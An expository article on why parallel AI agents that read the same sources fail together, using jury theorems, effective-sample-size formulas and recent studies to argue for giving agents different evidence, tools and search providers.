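# Giving parallel AI agents different inputs so that they do not fail together

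## How parallel agents come to share a mistake

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, opening documents and running code, and then reports an answer. Because a single run is often wrong, developers commonly set several agents, or several runs of one agent, to work separately on the same task. A merging rule then turns these parallel attempts into one result. The simplest merging rule is a majority vote. Another has a judge, usually a further language model, select one of the attempts. Either way, the developer is counting on the other attempts not to go wrong when one does. Input diversification means deliberately giving the attempts different evidence, tools, environments or tests to make them less likely to fail together.

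Suppose a purchasing department asks three research agents whether a supplier's safety certificate is still valid. All three query the same search index, where the top result is a trade directory that lists the certificate as current. The issuing body withdrew the certificate months ago, but the directory has not been updated. Each agent reads the page correctly, reasons soundly from it and answers yes, so the wrong answer gets all three votes. The agents did not copy one another, and reading the page more carefully would not have helped, because the page itself was wrong.

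A joint failure occurs when two or more attempts are wrong on the same task. A common cause is one upstream fault that can make several attempts wrong at once, and here it is the directory page. Jurors who never speak to each other can also share a common cause of error, because they hear the same witness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call it a tempting mistake to think that voters who do not influence each other are therefore statistically independent.

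Something similar to the certificate case has happened on the open web. Futurism reported in February 2026 that a BBC reporter, Thomas Germain, had published a blog post boasting of invented hot-dog-eating feats, and that within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating them. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them. Smithsonian Magazine describes an earlier case in which researchers made up a disease, "bixonimania", and in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all treated it as real. These anecdotes give no failure rate, but they show that one false text can reach products from competing companies. Claude's exception shows that exposure to a fault does not always lead to failure.

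### Separating the common cause from the rest

Let $F_1$ equal 1 when agent 1 is wrong on a task and 0 when it is right, and let $F_2$ do the same for agent 2. The covariance of $F_1$ and $F_2$ is the share of tasks on which both are wrong, minus the share one would expect if their failures had nothing to do with each other. Zero means no tendency to fail together, and a positive value means joint failure is more common than chance. Now let $Z$ stand for the state of the possible common cause: 1 if the page is wrong, 0 if it is sound. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, apply a standard identity to groups of agents that approve changes to computer infrastructure:

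$$\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2\mid Z)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[F_1\mid Z],\,\mathbb{E}[F_2\mid Z]\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and the bar means "given the state of". $\mathrm{Cov}(F_1,F_2\mid Z)$ is the agents' remaining tendency to fail together once the state of the page is fixed, and the formula averages it over sound and wrong pages. This term is positive if, for example, both agents run on a model that misreads certificate dates. $\mathbb{E}[F_1\mid Z]$ is agent 1's failure rate for a given state of the page, low when the page is sound and high when it is wrong. Agent 2's rate rises and falls with the same page. The common cause creates the covariance between these two rates, which can be large even when the agents read the page independently.

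The identity holds for any choice of $Z$. If the analyst leaves a shared cause out of $Z$, such as a common prompt or model, its effect is counted in the remaining part. A claim that agents are independent "apart from the source" therefore depends on how completely the analyst has listed their shared causes.

### A floor that more agents cannot lower

This example uses invented rates to illustrate the effect. The page the agents read is wrong on 5% of tasks, and it then leads them all to the same wrong answer. On the other 95%, the page is correct and each agent independently errs 10% of the time. A single agent therefore fails on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% of tasks.

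When the page is correct, a vote among three agents fails only if at least two of them err, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. The vote always fails when the page is wrong, so overall it fails on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7% of tasks. The table continues the calculation and compares the results with the failure rate for agents that also err 14.5% of the time, but independently.

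| Agents voting | Vote fails, shared page | Vote fails, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 11 | 5.03% | 0.2% |

With more agents, a vote can correct individual misreadings but not an error in the page they all read, so the failure rate approaches 5% and never goes below it. Two agents are both wrong on 5.95% of tasks, where independence would predict 2.1%. The difference, about 0.038, is the covariance, and all of it comes from the shared page. When the page is sound, the agents err independently, and when it is wrong, both always fail, so the covariance within each case is zero.

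Changing the merging rule does not help either. When the page is wrong, no attempt contains the right answer, so even a perfect judge cannot select one. The oracle union, which is the share of tasks that at least one attempt got right, cannot exceed 95% here.

Dietrich and List (2004) proved the general result in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 says that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. But jurors who hear the same evidence are independent only given that evidence. If ten jurors have acquitted a defendant whom an observer knows to be guilty, the observer will suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. In Dietrich and List's model, the probability that the majority is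 right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is 95% in the certificate example. In most earlier models of dependent jurors, it still approached 1, but more slowly.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) derives the matching floor for parallel samples from language models. It gives each task a latent failure rate, the chance that any one attempt goes wrong, and shows that a large vote fails on the tasks where this rate is above one half. The wrong page in the certificate example therefore need not fool every agent. If it fools each agent independently with probability 70%, a large enough vote still fails on every task with a wrong page, and the floor stays at 5%. If the probability is 40%, a large enough vote would get those tasks right.

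Anchan and Sen also warn against inferring the floor from a correlation. The two agents above have an error rate of 14.5% and an error correlation of 0.31. Under their bound, those two numbers are compatible with any floor from zero to about 23%. We can tell from the correlation that agents fail together, but not whether a majority of them do.

Some voting designs rely on agents making independent errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that five voters with a 5% error rate each bring the error down to 0.11%. Its baseline treats errors as independent because the runs use different random seeds and sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how much a model's output varies), although the paper considers correlated errors separately. The arithmetic is correct, but if the 5% came entirely from one bad page that every voter read, the vote would still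 be wrong 5% of the time, whether there were five voters or fifty.

### Why a different model does not fix a bad page

Model diversity means using different language models, prompts or sampling settings, whether or not the inputs differ. It is the more familiar remedy, partly because a developer can do it just by changing a model name. Input diversification changes what the agents read and run, so it addresses different shared causes of failure. Even if the three agents in the certificate case were flawless readers from three companies, the vote would still fail on the 5% of tasks where the directory is wrong. He and Yu call this kind of variety "nominal diversity" and argue that it gives no structural protection against corrupted evidence that all the agents use.

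Agents that consult different sources can still share a mistake if they run on the same model. Three runs of one model could consult three unrelated registries, which protects them against a fault in any one registry, and all three could still misread "valid until" in the same way. He and Yu explicitly do not claim that their arrangement, which gives separate evidence to runs of a single model, is resilient to a fault in the model family.

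Varying the prompt or the random seed is the weakest form of model diversity. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, starts from the observation that a model given the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the seed. The study tried to prevent this by giving the voting agents different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, but this did not work. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), repeated samples of one model often gave the same wrong answer, with intra-class correlations (the similarity of answers to the same question) between 0.53 and 0.97.

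### How often different models make the same error

Switching to a different model reduces shared mistakes more than switching seeds does, though less than the variety of companies and names would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, compares the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

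Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. This is a problem for voting systems, because the most accurate models, which their builders would most like to combine, also overlap most in their errors.

The study measures which wrong answer two models give when both fail, not how often they fail together. A tempting wrong option can also lead both models to the same answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer to measuring joint failure, and uses much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better on 400 pairs with known answers. The three were right 91–93% of the time, their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were all wrong together 7.7 times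 as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Each judge made few errors, so the correlation estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), but even the lower end is far from zero. Judges from different companies were about as correlated with each other (0.42) as three Gemini models were (0.40).

A common way to express such a correlation is the effective number of attempts, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of attempts and $\rho$ their average error correlation. For the three frontier judges, it is 1.41. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at 0.906 between draws of one model and at 0.591 between draws of different models. Thirty draws are then equivalent to 1.10 independent draws if they come from a single model and 1.65 if they come from different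 models, so model diversity gives a real but small gain. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number describes the loss of statistical information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download) shared few errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the weaker judges made many errors, so a mixed panel of eleven voted correctly on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three highly correlated frontier judges.

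*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors. Some of the gap to the best model surely comes from giving the weakest models an equal vote. But 15 independent voters with this group's average accuracy of about 75% would reach roughly 98%, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy a great deal. Several of the hardest questions also asked about a legal document that nobody had supplied, a problem that no choice of model can fix.

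Not all measurements agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini were nearly uncorrelated, at 0.12, while the weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average. The second study used 62 tasks and scored how far each response deviated from what the task required, so it did not directly count shared wrong answers. Its results are still a reason to measure the correlation for the particular models and task before assuming a figure. None of these studies varied what the models read, so they cannot show how much separate inputs would help.

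A developer can vary several kinds of input. Agents can query different search providers or read different document collections. They can use separately written tools, such as two programs that compute the same quantity, and work in environments with different operating systems or software versions. The developer can also check their work with separately written tests, so that one faulty test does not let the same error through in every attempt.

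## What a second source adds that a second agent does not

Suppose the purchasing department in the certificate example can run one more agent. The new agent could read the trade directory that the others have already read, or the issuing body's own register. Either option takes one extra run and produces one extra report, but the two reports would differ greatly in value. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calculates this difference in a simple statistical model and tests the model's predictions on a real language model. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network poses as many.

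### Source error and reading error

In Bara's model, agents estimate a number, such as a company's quarterly revenue, whose true value is $\Theta$. They cannot observe $\Theta$ and can only read a document that may record it incorrectly. This document is the origin, and the value it gives is $E=\Theta+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the source error. Agent $i$ reads the origin and reports $R_i=E+\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is that agent's reading error. Both kinds of error average zero. Source error has variance (average squared size) $\sigma^2$, and reading error has variance $\nu^2$. In the simplest version, all the errors are independent.

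Suppose $m$ agents read the same origin and a merging rule averages their reports. Every report contains the same source error, so averaging does nothing to it. The reading errors are separate draws, some too high and some too low, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their average is $\nu^2/m$. The averaged report therefore misses the truth with variance $\sigma^2+\nu^2/m$. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it rises as the errors shrink:

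$$J_{\text{one origin}}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\nu^2/m}$$

Now give each of the $m$ agents a separate origin with its own independent source error. Each report misses the truth with variance $\sigma^2+\nu^2$, and averaging divides all of that by $m$:

$$J_{m\text{ origins}}=\frac{m}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

When agents share one origin, precision approaches $1/\sigma^2$ as the number of agents grows but never exceeds it. When each agent has a separate origin, precision grows in proportion to the number of agents. The table shows the case $\sigma^2=\nu^2=1$.

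| Agents | Precision, one shared origin | Precision, one origin each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 8.00 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 16.00 |

A second agent adds 0.50 to the precision if it reads a different document from the first agent, and 0.17 if it rereads the same one. A third reader of the same document adds 0.08, and a fourth adds 0.05. Two agents with separate origins reach a precision of exactly 1. Agents that share an origin approach 1 but never reach it, and a thousand of them would have a precision of 0.999.

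Two agents on two origins match infinitely many agents on one origin only when the two variances are equal. Rereading is worth more if the documents are accurate but hard to read. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\nu^2=4$, two agents on two origins have a precision of 0.40, while three agents on one origin have 0.43. A developer who can find only one good document may therefore still gain from extra runs. But three agents on three origins would reach 0.60, and in this model separate origins always give higher precision than a shared one for the same number of agents.

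Real systems often fall between the two extremes, with several agents on each of several documents. If $n$ agents are spread evenly over $k$ origins, the same reasoning gives a variance of $\sigma^2/k+\nu^2/n$. Adding origins reduces the source error, $\sigma^2/k$, and adding agents reduces the reading error, $\nu^2/n$. If $\sigma^2$ and $\nu^2$ are both 1, sixteen agents on two origins have a precision of 1.78, while four agents with one origin each have a precision of 2.00.

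All of this assumes that the origins are equally accurate. A second source has to be reasonably accurate, as well as separate, to add more than a second reading of the first. Suppose the first document has a source variance of 1 and the second has a source variance of 9. One agent on each document gives a precision of 0.60, even with the best possible weights, while two agents on the first document give 0.67. A plain average across the two documents gives only 0.33, which is worse than a single agent reading the first.

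### The effective number of reports

Two reports from one origin have correlated errors because they share the source error. The correlation is the fraction of each report's error variance that comes from the origin:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

Rewriting the one-origin precision in terms of $\rho$ gives

$$J_{\text{one origin}}=\frac{m_{\text{eff}}}{\sigma^2+\nu^2},\qquad m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

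This is the same effective number by which three frontier judges counted as 1.41 independent ones. In Bara's model, $m$ reports from one origin are exactly as precise as $m_{\text{eff}}$ reports from separate origins. When the two variances are equal, $\rho$ is 0.5, so ten reports from one document are as precise as 10/5.5 = 1.82 reports from different documents. The effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

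The formula is much older than language models. Bara traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling, where it describes how little a pollster gains by interviewing many people in the same neighbourhood. Clemen and Winkler applied similar reasoning to forecasts and expert estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

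In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five of them were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

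*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth? (2026)* points out that the formula gives a true ratio of variances only when the judges' error variances are equal. They are nearly equal in Kohli's panel, because the models' error rates all lie between 28% and 36%. The formula is less reliable for a panel in which one judge errs 5% of the time and another 30%.

The effective number also has a version for yes-or-no reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, consider a source that issues three reports, each correct 65% of the time. If all three agree, they count as 3 independent reports when the correlation between them is 0, as 1.70 when it is 0.3, as 1.27 when it is 0.6 and as 1 when they are copies. Bara's formula would give 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle cases, slightly overstating the reports' combined weight. If the reports split two against one,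 they count as exactly one report.

Shao and colleagues then gave language models six such reports from two sources, along with the exact correlation and a list of which reports shared a source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three identical copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. Telling the models to count each source only once hurt accuracy when the reports had independent errors. It moved the answers of Opus and Sol from almost exact to about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. Several reports from one source can carry as little evidence as a single report or as much as the same number of independent reports, so a rule that always counts them as one discards evidence. The models in this test were given the correlation, which an agent searching the web rarely knows.

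### What another reading can recover

However many agents read a document, they cannot extract information about the truth that the document does not contain. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be any collection of reports that agents produce from the origin $E$ alone. Then

$$I(\Theta;Y)\le I(\Theta;E)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is that the truth can affect the reports only by affecting the document. Suppose the trade directory would show "valid" both for a certificate in force and for one withdrawn last month. An agent that reads only the directory sees the same page in either case. It can summarise, translate or criticise that page, and other agents can debate the result, but nothing they write can depend on whether the certificate has been withdrawn.

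The inequality limits how much information all readings of a document can extract together, but one reading rarely extracts all of it. If the first agent overlooks a footnote, a second agent can still find it. In Bara's model, extra readings add nothing only when reading error is zero, so that every report is a perfect copy of the document.

The exception is information a model learned in training. An agent asked only to paraphrase the directory might correct the supplier's entry because its training data included the issuing body's suspension of that supplier. The model's parameters would then be a second origin for the report, alongside the directory. Changing the model can therefore add new evidence, although the developer has no record of where that evidence came from.

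Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, had seven models extract measurements and experimental conditions from 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart muscle protein. Each model read each paper five times. On average, a model got 76.4% of the values right in all five runs and 4.4% wrong in all five. Rereading could help only with the other 19.2%, which changed between right and wrong across runs.

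It helped more when the model was more erratic. Kimi K2.6 averaged 82.5% over its five runs, and keeping the values it got right in at least three of them raised its score to 89.0%. The same step raised GPT-5.5's score from 95.7% to 96.7% and did not raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Romanov and colleagues scored the models mainly on whether they reported what the papers state. If a laboratory had measured a value wrongly in the 1980s, a model that copied it faithfully would still have scored a point. The gains therefore reflect fewer reading errors, and the study does not estimate source error. Some errors fell between the two kinds, because two of the papers were available only as scanned images and text recognition garbled the exponents in their numbers. A clean copy would remove that fault, but another run on the same scan may well repeat it.

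### When the agents misread in the same way

So far the reading errors have been independent, which is unlikely when the readers are runs of one model. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation between two agents' reading errors on the same document. Each reading error then splits into a part that all the agents share, with variance $\gamma\nu^2$, and a part of the agent's own, with variance $(1-\gamma)\nu^2$. Averaging shrinks only the agent's own part, so the averaged report misses the truth with variance

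$$\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2+\frac{(1-\gamma)\nu^2}{m}$$

As the number of agents grows, the last term vanishes and the precision approaches $1/(\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2)$. This is lower than the earlier ceiling of $1/\sigma^2$ because a misreading that every agent shares has the same effect as an error in the document. With both variances at 1 and $\gamma=0.5$, the ceiling falls from 1 to 0.67, which is the precision two agents would reach if their reading errors were independent.

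Using different models helps here because they are less likely to misread a document in the same way. In a second task, Romanov and colleagues had models check ten papers on brain organoids (small lab-grown clusters of brain tissue) against 23 reporting guidelines. Where two human reviewers agreed on the answer, a vote among five runs of one model matched them 89.2% of the time, while a vote among five different models reading the same papers matched them 93.3% of the time.

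Agreement among runs of one model is weak evidence that they are right. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions (2026)* tested the extraction of facts from court rulings and found that repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Terra generally agreed with each other more than with the correct annotations.

A second document can also remove a shared misreading if something in the first document caused it. For example, if an odd table layout confuses a model, a document with a plainer layout avoids the problem. But a model that habitually misreads a phrase such as "valid until" will do so in every document that contains it.

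### Bara's experiments

Bara first ran a simulation with every variance set to 1 and a merging rule that treated all reports as independent. The 95% intervals around the rule's estimates should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but with 32 reports from one origin, they did so only 38.1% of the time. Bara built the dependence between reports into the simulation, so this result is a check on the formulas, not evidence of how real agents behave.

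Bara then tested the predictions in more than 20,000 calls to one small language model, in the class of Anthropic's Haiku. The model read short memos about companies, which were fictional so that it could not rely on what it had learned in training. Each company had a true quarterly revenue, typically between 400 and 600, and each memo's total differed from it by an error with a standard deviation of 50. The memos did not state the total. They gave one segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the sum. Bara estimated the variances on 100 companies before running the main test on 300 others.

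In the first experiment, as the number of reports on a single memo rose from 1 to 32, the rule that assumed independence narrowed its intervals as if each report were new evidence. Coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true revenue, fell from 0.940 to 0.263. At 32 reports, the typical error was more than five times as large as the rule estimated.

The second experiment held the number of reports at 16 and varied how many memos they came from. With one memo, the rule that assumes independence had a coverage of 0.400, while a rule that accounts for shared origins had a coverage of 0.860. The first rule's coverage rose as Bara added memos and reached 0.927 when each report had its own, because its assumption had become true. The origin-aware rule did no better at that point. That rule also needs a record of where each report came from, since Bara proves that this cannot in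 general be determined from the reports' text.

Coverage measures how overconfident the merging rule is. An estimate can stay equally accurate while its interval becomes far too narrow, so the fall to 0.263 does not mean the estimates got worse. The errors of the averaged reports are a better measure of the effect on accuracy. A single reading of a memo missed the true revenue with a standard deviation of about 96, and averaging 32 readings of the same memo reduced this only to about 87. With 16 readings of 16 different memos, the typical error was 23.5.

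Under Bara's simpler model, 32 readings should have reduced the variance by about 65%, but they reduced it by only 18% because the AI model tended to make the same mistake each time it read a given memo. Bara estimated the correlation of these reading errors at 0.719, using only the 100 companies set aside beforehand. With this correlation included, the formula fitted the results for every number of reports, and intervals that allowed for it had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara labels this part exploratory because the decision to test it came after the simpler model had failed.

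By the effective-number formula and Bara's estimates, 32 reports on one memo would be equivalent to 2.8 reports on separate memos if reading errors were independent. The measured correlation reduces that to 1.2.

Separate memos helped partly because of how the experiment was designed. Bara drew each memo's error independently, so averaging across memos was bound to help as long as the model could read them tolerably well. The experiment showed that it could, and that its misreadings were not similar enough across memos to undo the benefit. The model reported values that were too low by about 11 on average, but correcting for this barely changed the results. Unlike these memos, real documents on one subject may share errors.

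The evidence is also limited to one model, one kind of synthetic document and numerical answers. The model was unreliable at arithmetic, so a stronger one might make fewer reading errors and gain even less from rereading. Bara tried a larger model but found it unsuitable because it had no temperature setting for producing independent repeat readings. The experiments show that errors cancel better across origins, but they did not measure how often two agents would both be wrong.

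### Votes on a yes-or-no question

Many agent tasks end in a choice, such as whether a certificate is valid, and a merging rule cannot average those answers. Dietrich and List's jury model covers this case and has the same two layers as Bara's. The state of the world (guilty or not guilty) affects the body of evidence, which affects the votes.

The model compares each juror with an ideal observer, who does not know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. It assumes that each juror is more than 50% likely to reach the ideal observer's verdict, whatever the evidence. Dietrich and List prove that the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1 as the jury grows. But the ideal observer can be wrong. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the best reading of the evidence may still be that this person was there. Even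 a very large majority is then wrong, which causes the 95% limit in the certificate example. Voting removes errors of interpretation but not errors in the evidence, just as averaging removes $\nu^2$ but not $\sigma^2$.

They also calculate how confident anyone should be after seeing the vote. Let $r$ be the probability of guilt before the vote, and let $p$ be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, taken here to be the same for guilty and innocent defendants. As the jury grows, the probability of guilt after a unanimous "guilty" vote approaches

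$$\frac{rp}{rp+(1-r)(1-p)}$$

If the prior probability of guilt $r$ is 50% and $p$ is 95%, the result is 95%. If $r$ is only 20%, the result falls to 83%. A court that requires more than 95% could not convict in either case, even if a jury of ten million voted unanimously. Likewise, a unanimous answer from fifty agents that read the same page deserves no more confidence than a perfect reading of that page.

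Dietrich and List contrast this with a jury in which every juror finds a separate, independent piece of evidence, so that Condorcet's original theorem can hold. This is the theoretical argument for giving agents different inputs, but the condition is strict because each additional juror needs a new independent item. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four meanings of "independent" for opinions. Which one applies depends on the network of causes behind the opinions, including any shared evidence.

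The result is a proof about a mathematical model, so it does not show how often real evidence misleads. It may also be too optimistic for language models, because it assumes that a juror is more likely than not to interpret any given evidence correctly. Romanov and colleagues' models got some values wrong in all five runs, which suggests that this assumption does not always hold. When it fails, Anchan and Sen's floor applies even if the document is accurate.

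Agents can also share both their evidence and their habits of interpretation. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, a set of slides by Dietrich, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis. They saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets and shared the same theoretical assumptions. Consulting more advisers like them would have solved neither problem. New data on the banks would have addressed the shared evidence, and economists from another school would have addressed the shared assumptions.

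Evidence can mislead a group of agents even when every item is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel (2026)*, agents read the same feed of truthful fragments, which together suggested a false rumour. The group accepted the rumour more than half the time, whether a majority vote or a judge that could read the original material decided the outcome. The agents could explain their answers differently while relying on the same unverified connection between the fragments.

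## Assigning agents different search providers

Bara could hand each agent its own memo, but an agent on the open web reads whatever its search provider returns. The nearest equivalent is to give each agent a different provider. A search provider here is a service such as Brave, Tavily or Exa that takes a query from a program and returns a ranked list of pages. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI products, covers 27 search products from 14 providers, so developers have many to choose from.

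A search provider's index, its stored copy of the web, determines which pages an agent can find, and the provider's ranking determines which ten or so the agent sees. Each result comes with a snippet, a short extract from the page, and agents often answer from the snippets alone, without opening the pages. A snippet shows the page as it was when the provider last visited it. In the certificate example, one provider might rank the outdated directory first, while another that visited the issuing body's register that week might show the withdrawal in its top snippet.

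*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 171,264 conversations donated by users of four chatbots. The search engines behind ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek returned on average 14.1, 9.2, 9.0 and 5.5 pages per query, respectively. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent only in DeepSeek's. Some of these differences surely reflect who the users were and what they asked. The engines' preferences also differed when all four companies' models received the same 1,000 prompts, but each model still decided when to search and wrote its own queries.

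The orchestrator, the program that starts the agents and collects their answers, assigns providers by giving every agent a search tool with the same name and description but connecting each tool to a different provider. A small adapter puts the results into a common format. The agents then search and read separately, and the orchestrator passes their answers to the merging rule. OpenRouter's *Live Web Search Benchmarks* describes a service that already lets developers choose Exa, Parallel, Perplexity or an AI company's own engine when setting up a search request.

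Some systems use several search providers but don't assign different ones to different agents. *HybridResearcher* (2026) queries Brave and uses Serper, which returns Google's results, only if Brave finds nothing. This doesn't protect against a wrong result such as the stale directory page, because Brave has still found something and Serper is never queried. The research agent in *AgentOrchestra* (2025) queries several engines at once and merges the results, on the grounds that engines differ in coverage, indexing and bias. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) does the same with seven scientific databases, and the other searches continue if one fails.

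Pooling results from several search providers makes an agent more likely to see both the right page and a wrong one, and three agents that read the same pool are exposed to the same bad pages. If each agent uses a different provider, a bad page that only one provider ranks highly reaches only one agent. The other agents may then disagree with that agent, which at least allows the merging rule to detect a problem.

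Benchmarks usually give every model the same search provider. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, uses Brave search for all models because scores depend heavily on the search tool. A developer who copies that setup into a voting system gives its agents a common cause of failure.

### Rewriting the query instead

A simpler option is to keep one provider and have each agent word its query differently, but agents do not reliably do this unprompted. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, ran one agent on the same 100 questions with each of three providers. For 74 questions, the agent's first query was word for word the same in all three runs.

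Rewriting a query can reach pages that the obvious wording misses. An agent that searches for "certificate withdrawal notices" may find the issuing body's announcement, while one that searches for the supplier's name and "valid certificate" gets the directory. But both queries go to the same index, so if it lacks the announcement or holds an old copy of the register, rewording the query won't retrieve the missing information.

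Superficial variety in queries also helps less than queries designed to find different things. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) tests a system that sends several queries at once. Replacing its usual queries with rephrasings lowered average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.416 to 0.397.

Forcing queries to differ can make their combined results worse. In *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026), a model proposes hypotheses about which category a piece of evidence belongs to, and the system turns them into queries. Telling the model to make its hypotheses diverse reduced the overlap between the queries' results, but together the queries found fewer correct categories because each one became worse. The share of correct categories in each query's top 200 results fell by 3 to 8 percentage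 points.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a planner to split each question into a few analytical angles, which parallel agents investigate separately. It argues that this is needed because sampling a model repeatedly diversifies the answers more than it diversifies the search for evidence. Splitting the question probably broadens the evidence more than rewording does, but it also moves towards a division of labour. If only one agent looks into the supplier's certification, no other agent checks its answer.

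Agents also rewrite their queries as they search. Amani and colleagues found that later queries draw increasingly on the results of earlier ones and become more specific about dates, places and names. A misleading first result can therefore influence later searches. For the same reason, two agents that start with the same query on different providers may soon be searching for different things.

*Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) observes that research agents often vary their queries but keep the search engine fixed. Few experiments have varied the engine and recorded the outcome for each question.

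### One agent, three providers

Selvam and Ghosh ran the most useful of these experiments. They drew their 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a set of 254 questions chosen to be difficult for agents that search the web. The benchmark labels the typical search results as conflicting for 57 of the 100 questions and unhelpful for the other 43. A single GPT-5.4 agent answered all 100 with Brave, then with Tavily, then with Firecrawl. The model, the prompt and a separate tool for opening pages stayed the same, and the agent had up to ten rounds per question and up to ten results per search.

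A second model, Kimi K2.6, labeled each page the agent saw by whether it supported or contradicted the correct answer. One of the researchers checked 180 of these labels and agreed with 94% of those that were clear enough to judge.

| Out of 100 questions | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Search results supported the correct answer before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
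| Support appeared only after the agent opened a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| At least one snippet contradicted the correct answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| The agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The scores are almost identical, but the agent reached them with different evidence. Brave's results supported the correct answer on nearly twice as many questions as either rival's. This may be partly because Brave returns more text, a median of 7,810 tokens (word fragments) per question against 2,704 for Firecrawl. Per thousand tokens, Brave and Firecrawl returned supporting results at similar rates. Tavily returned fewer supporting results than Brave but ranked half of them first, compared with 13% for each of the others.

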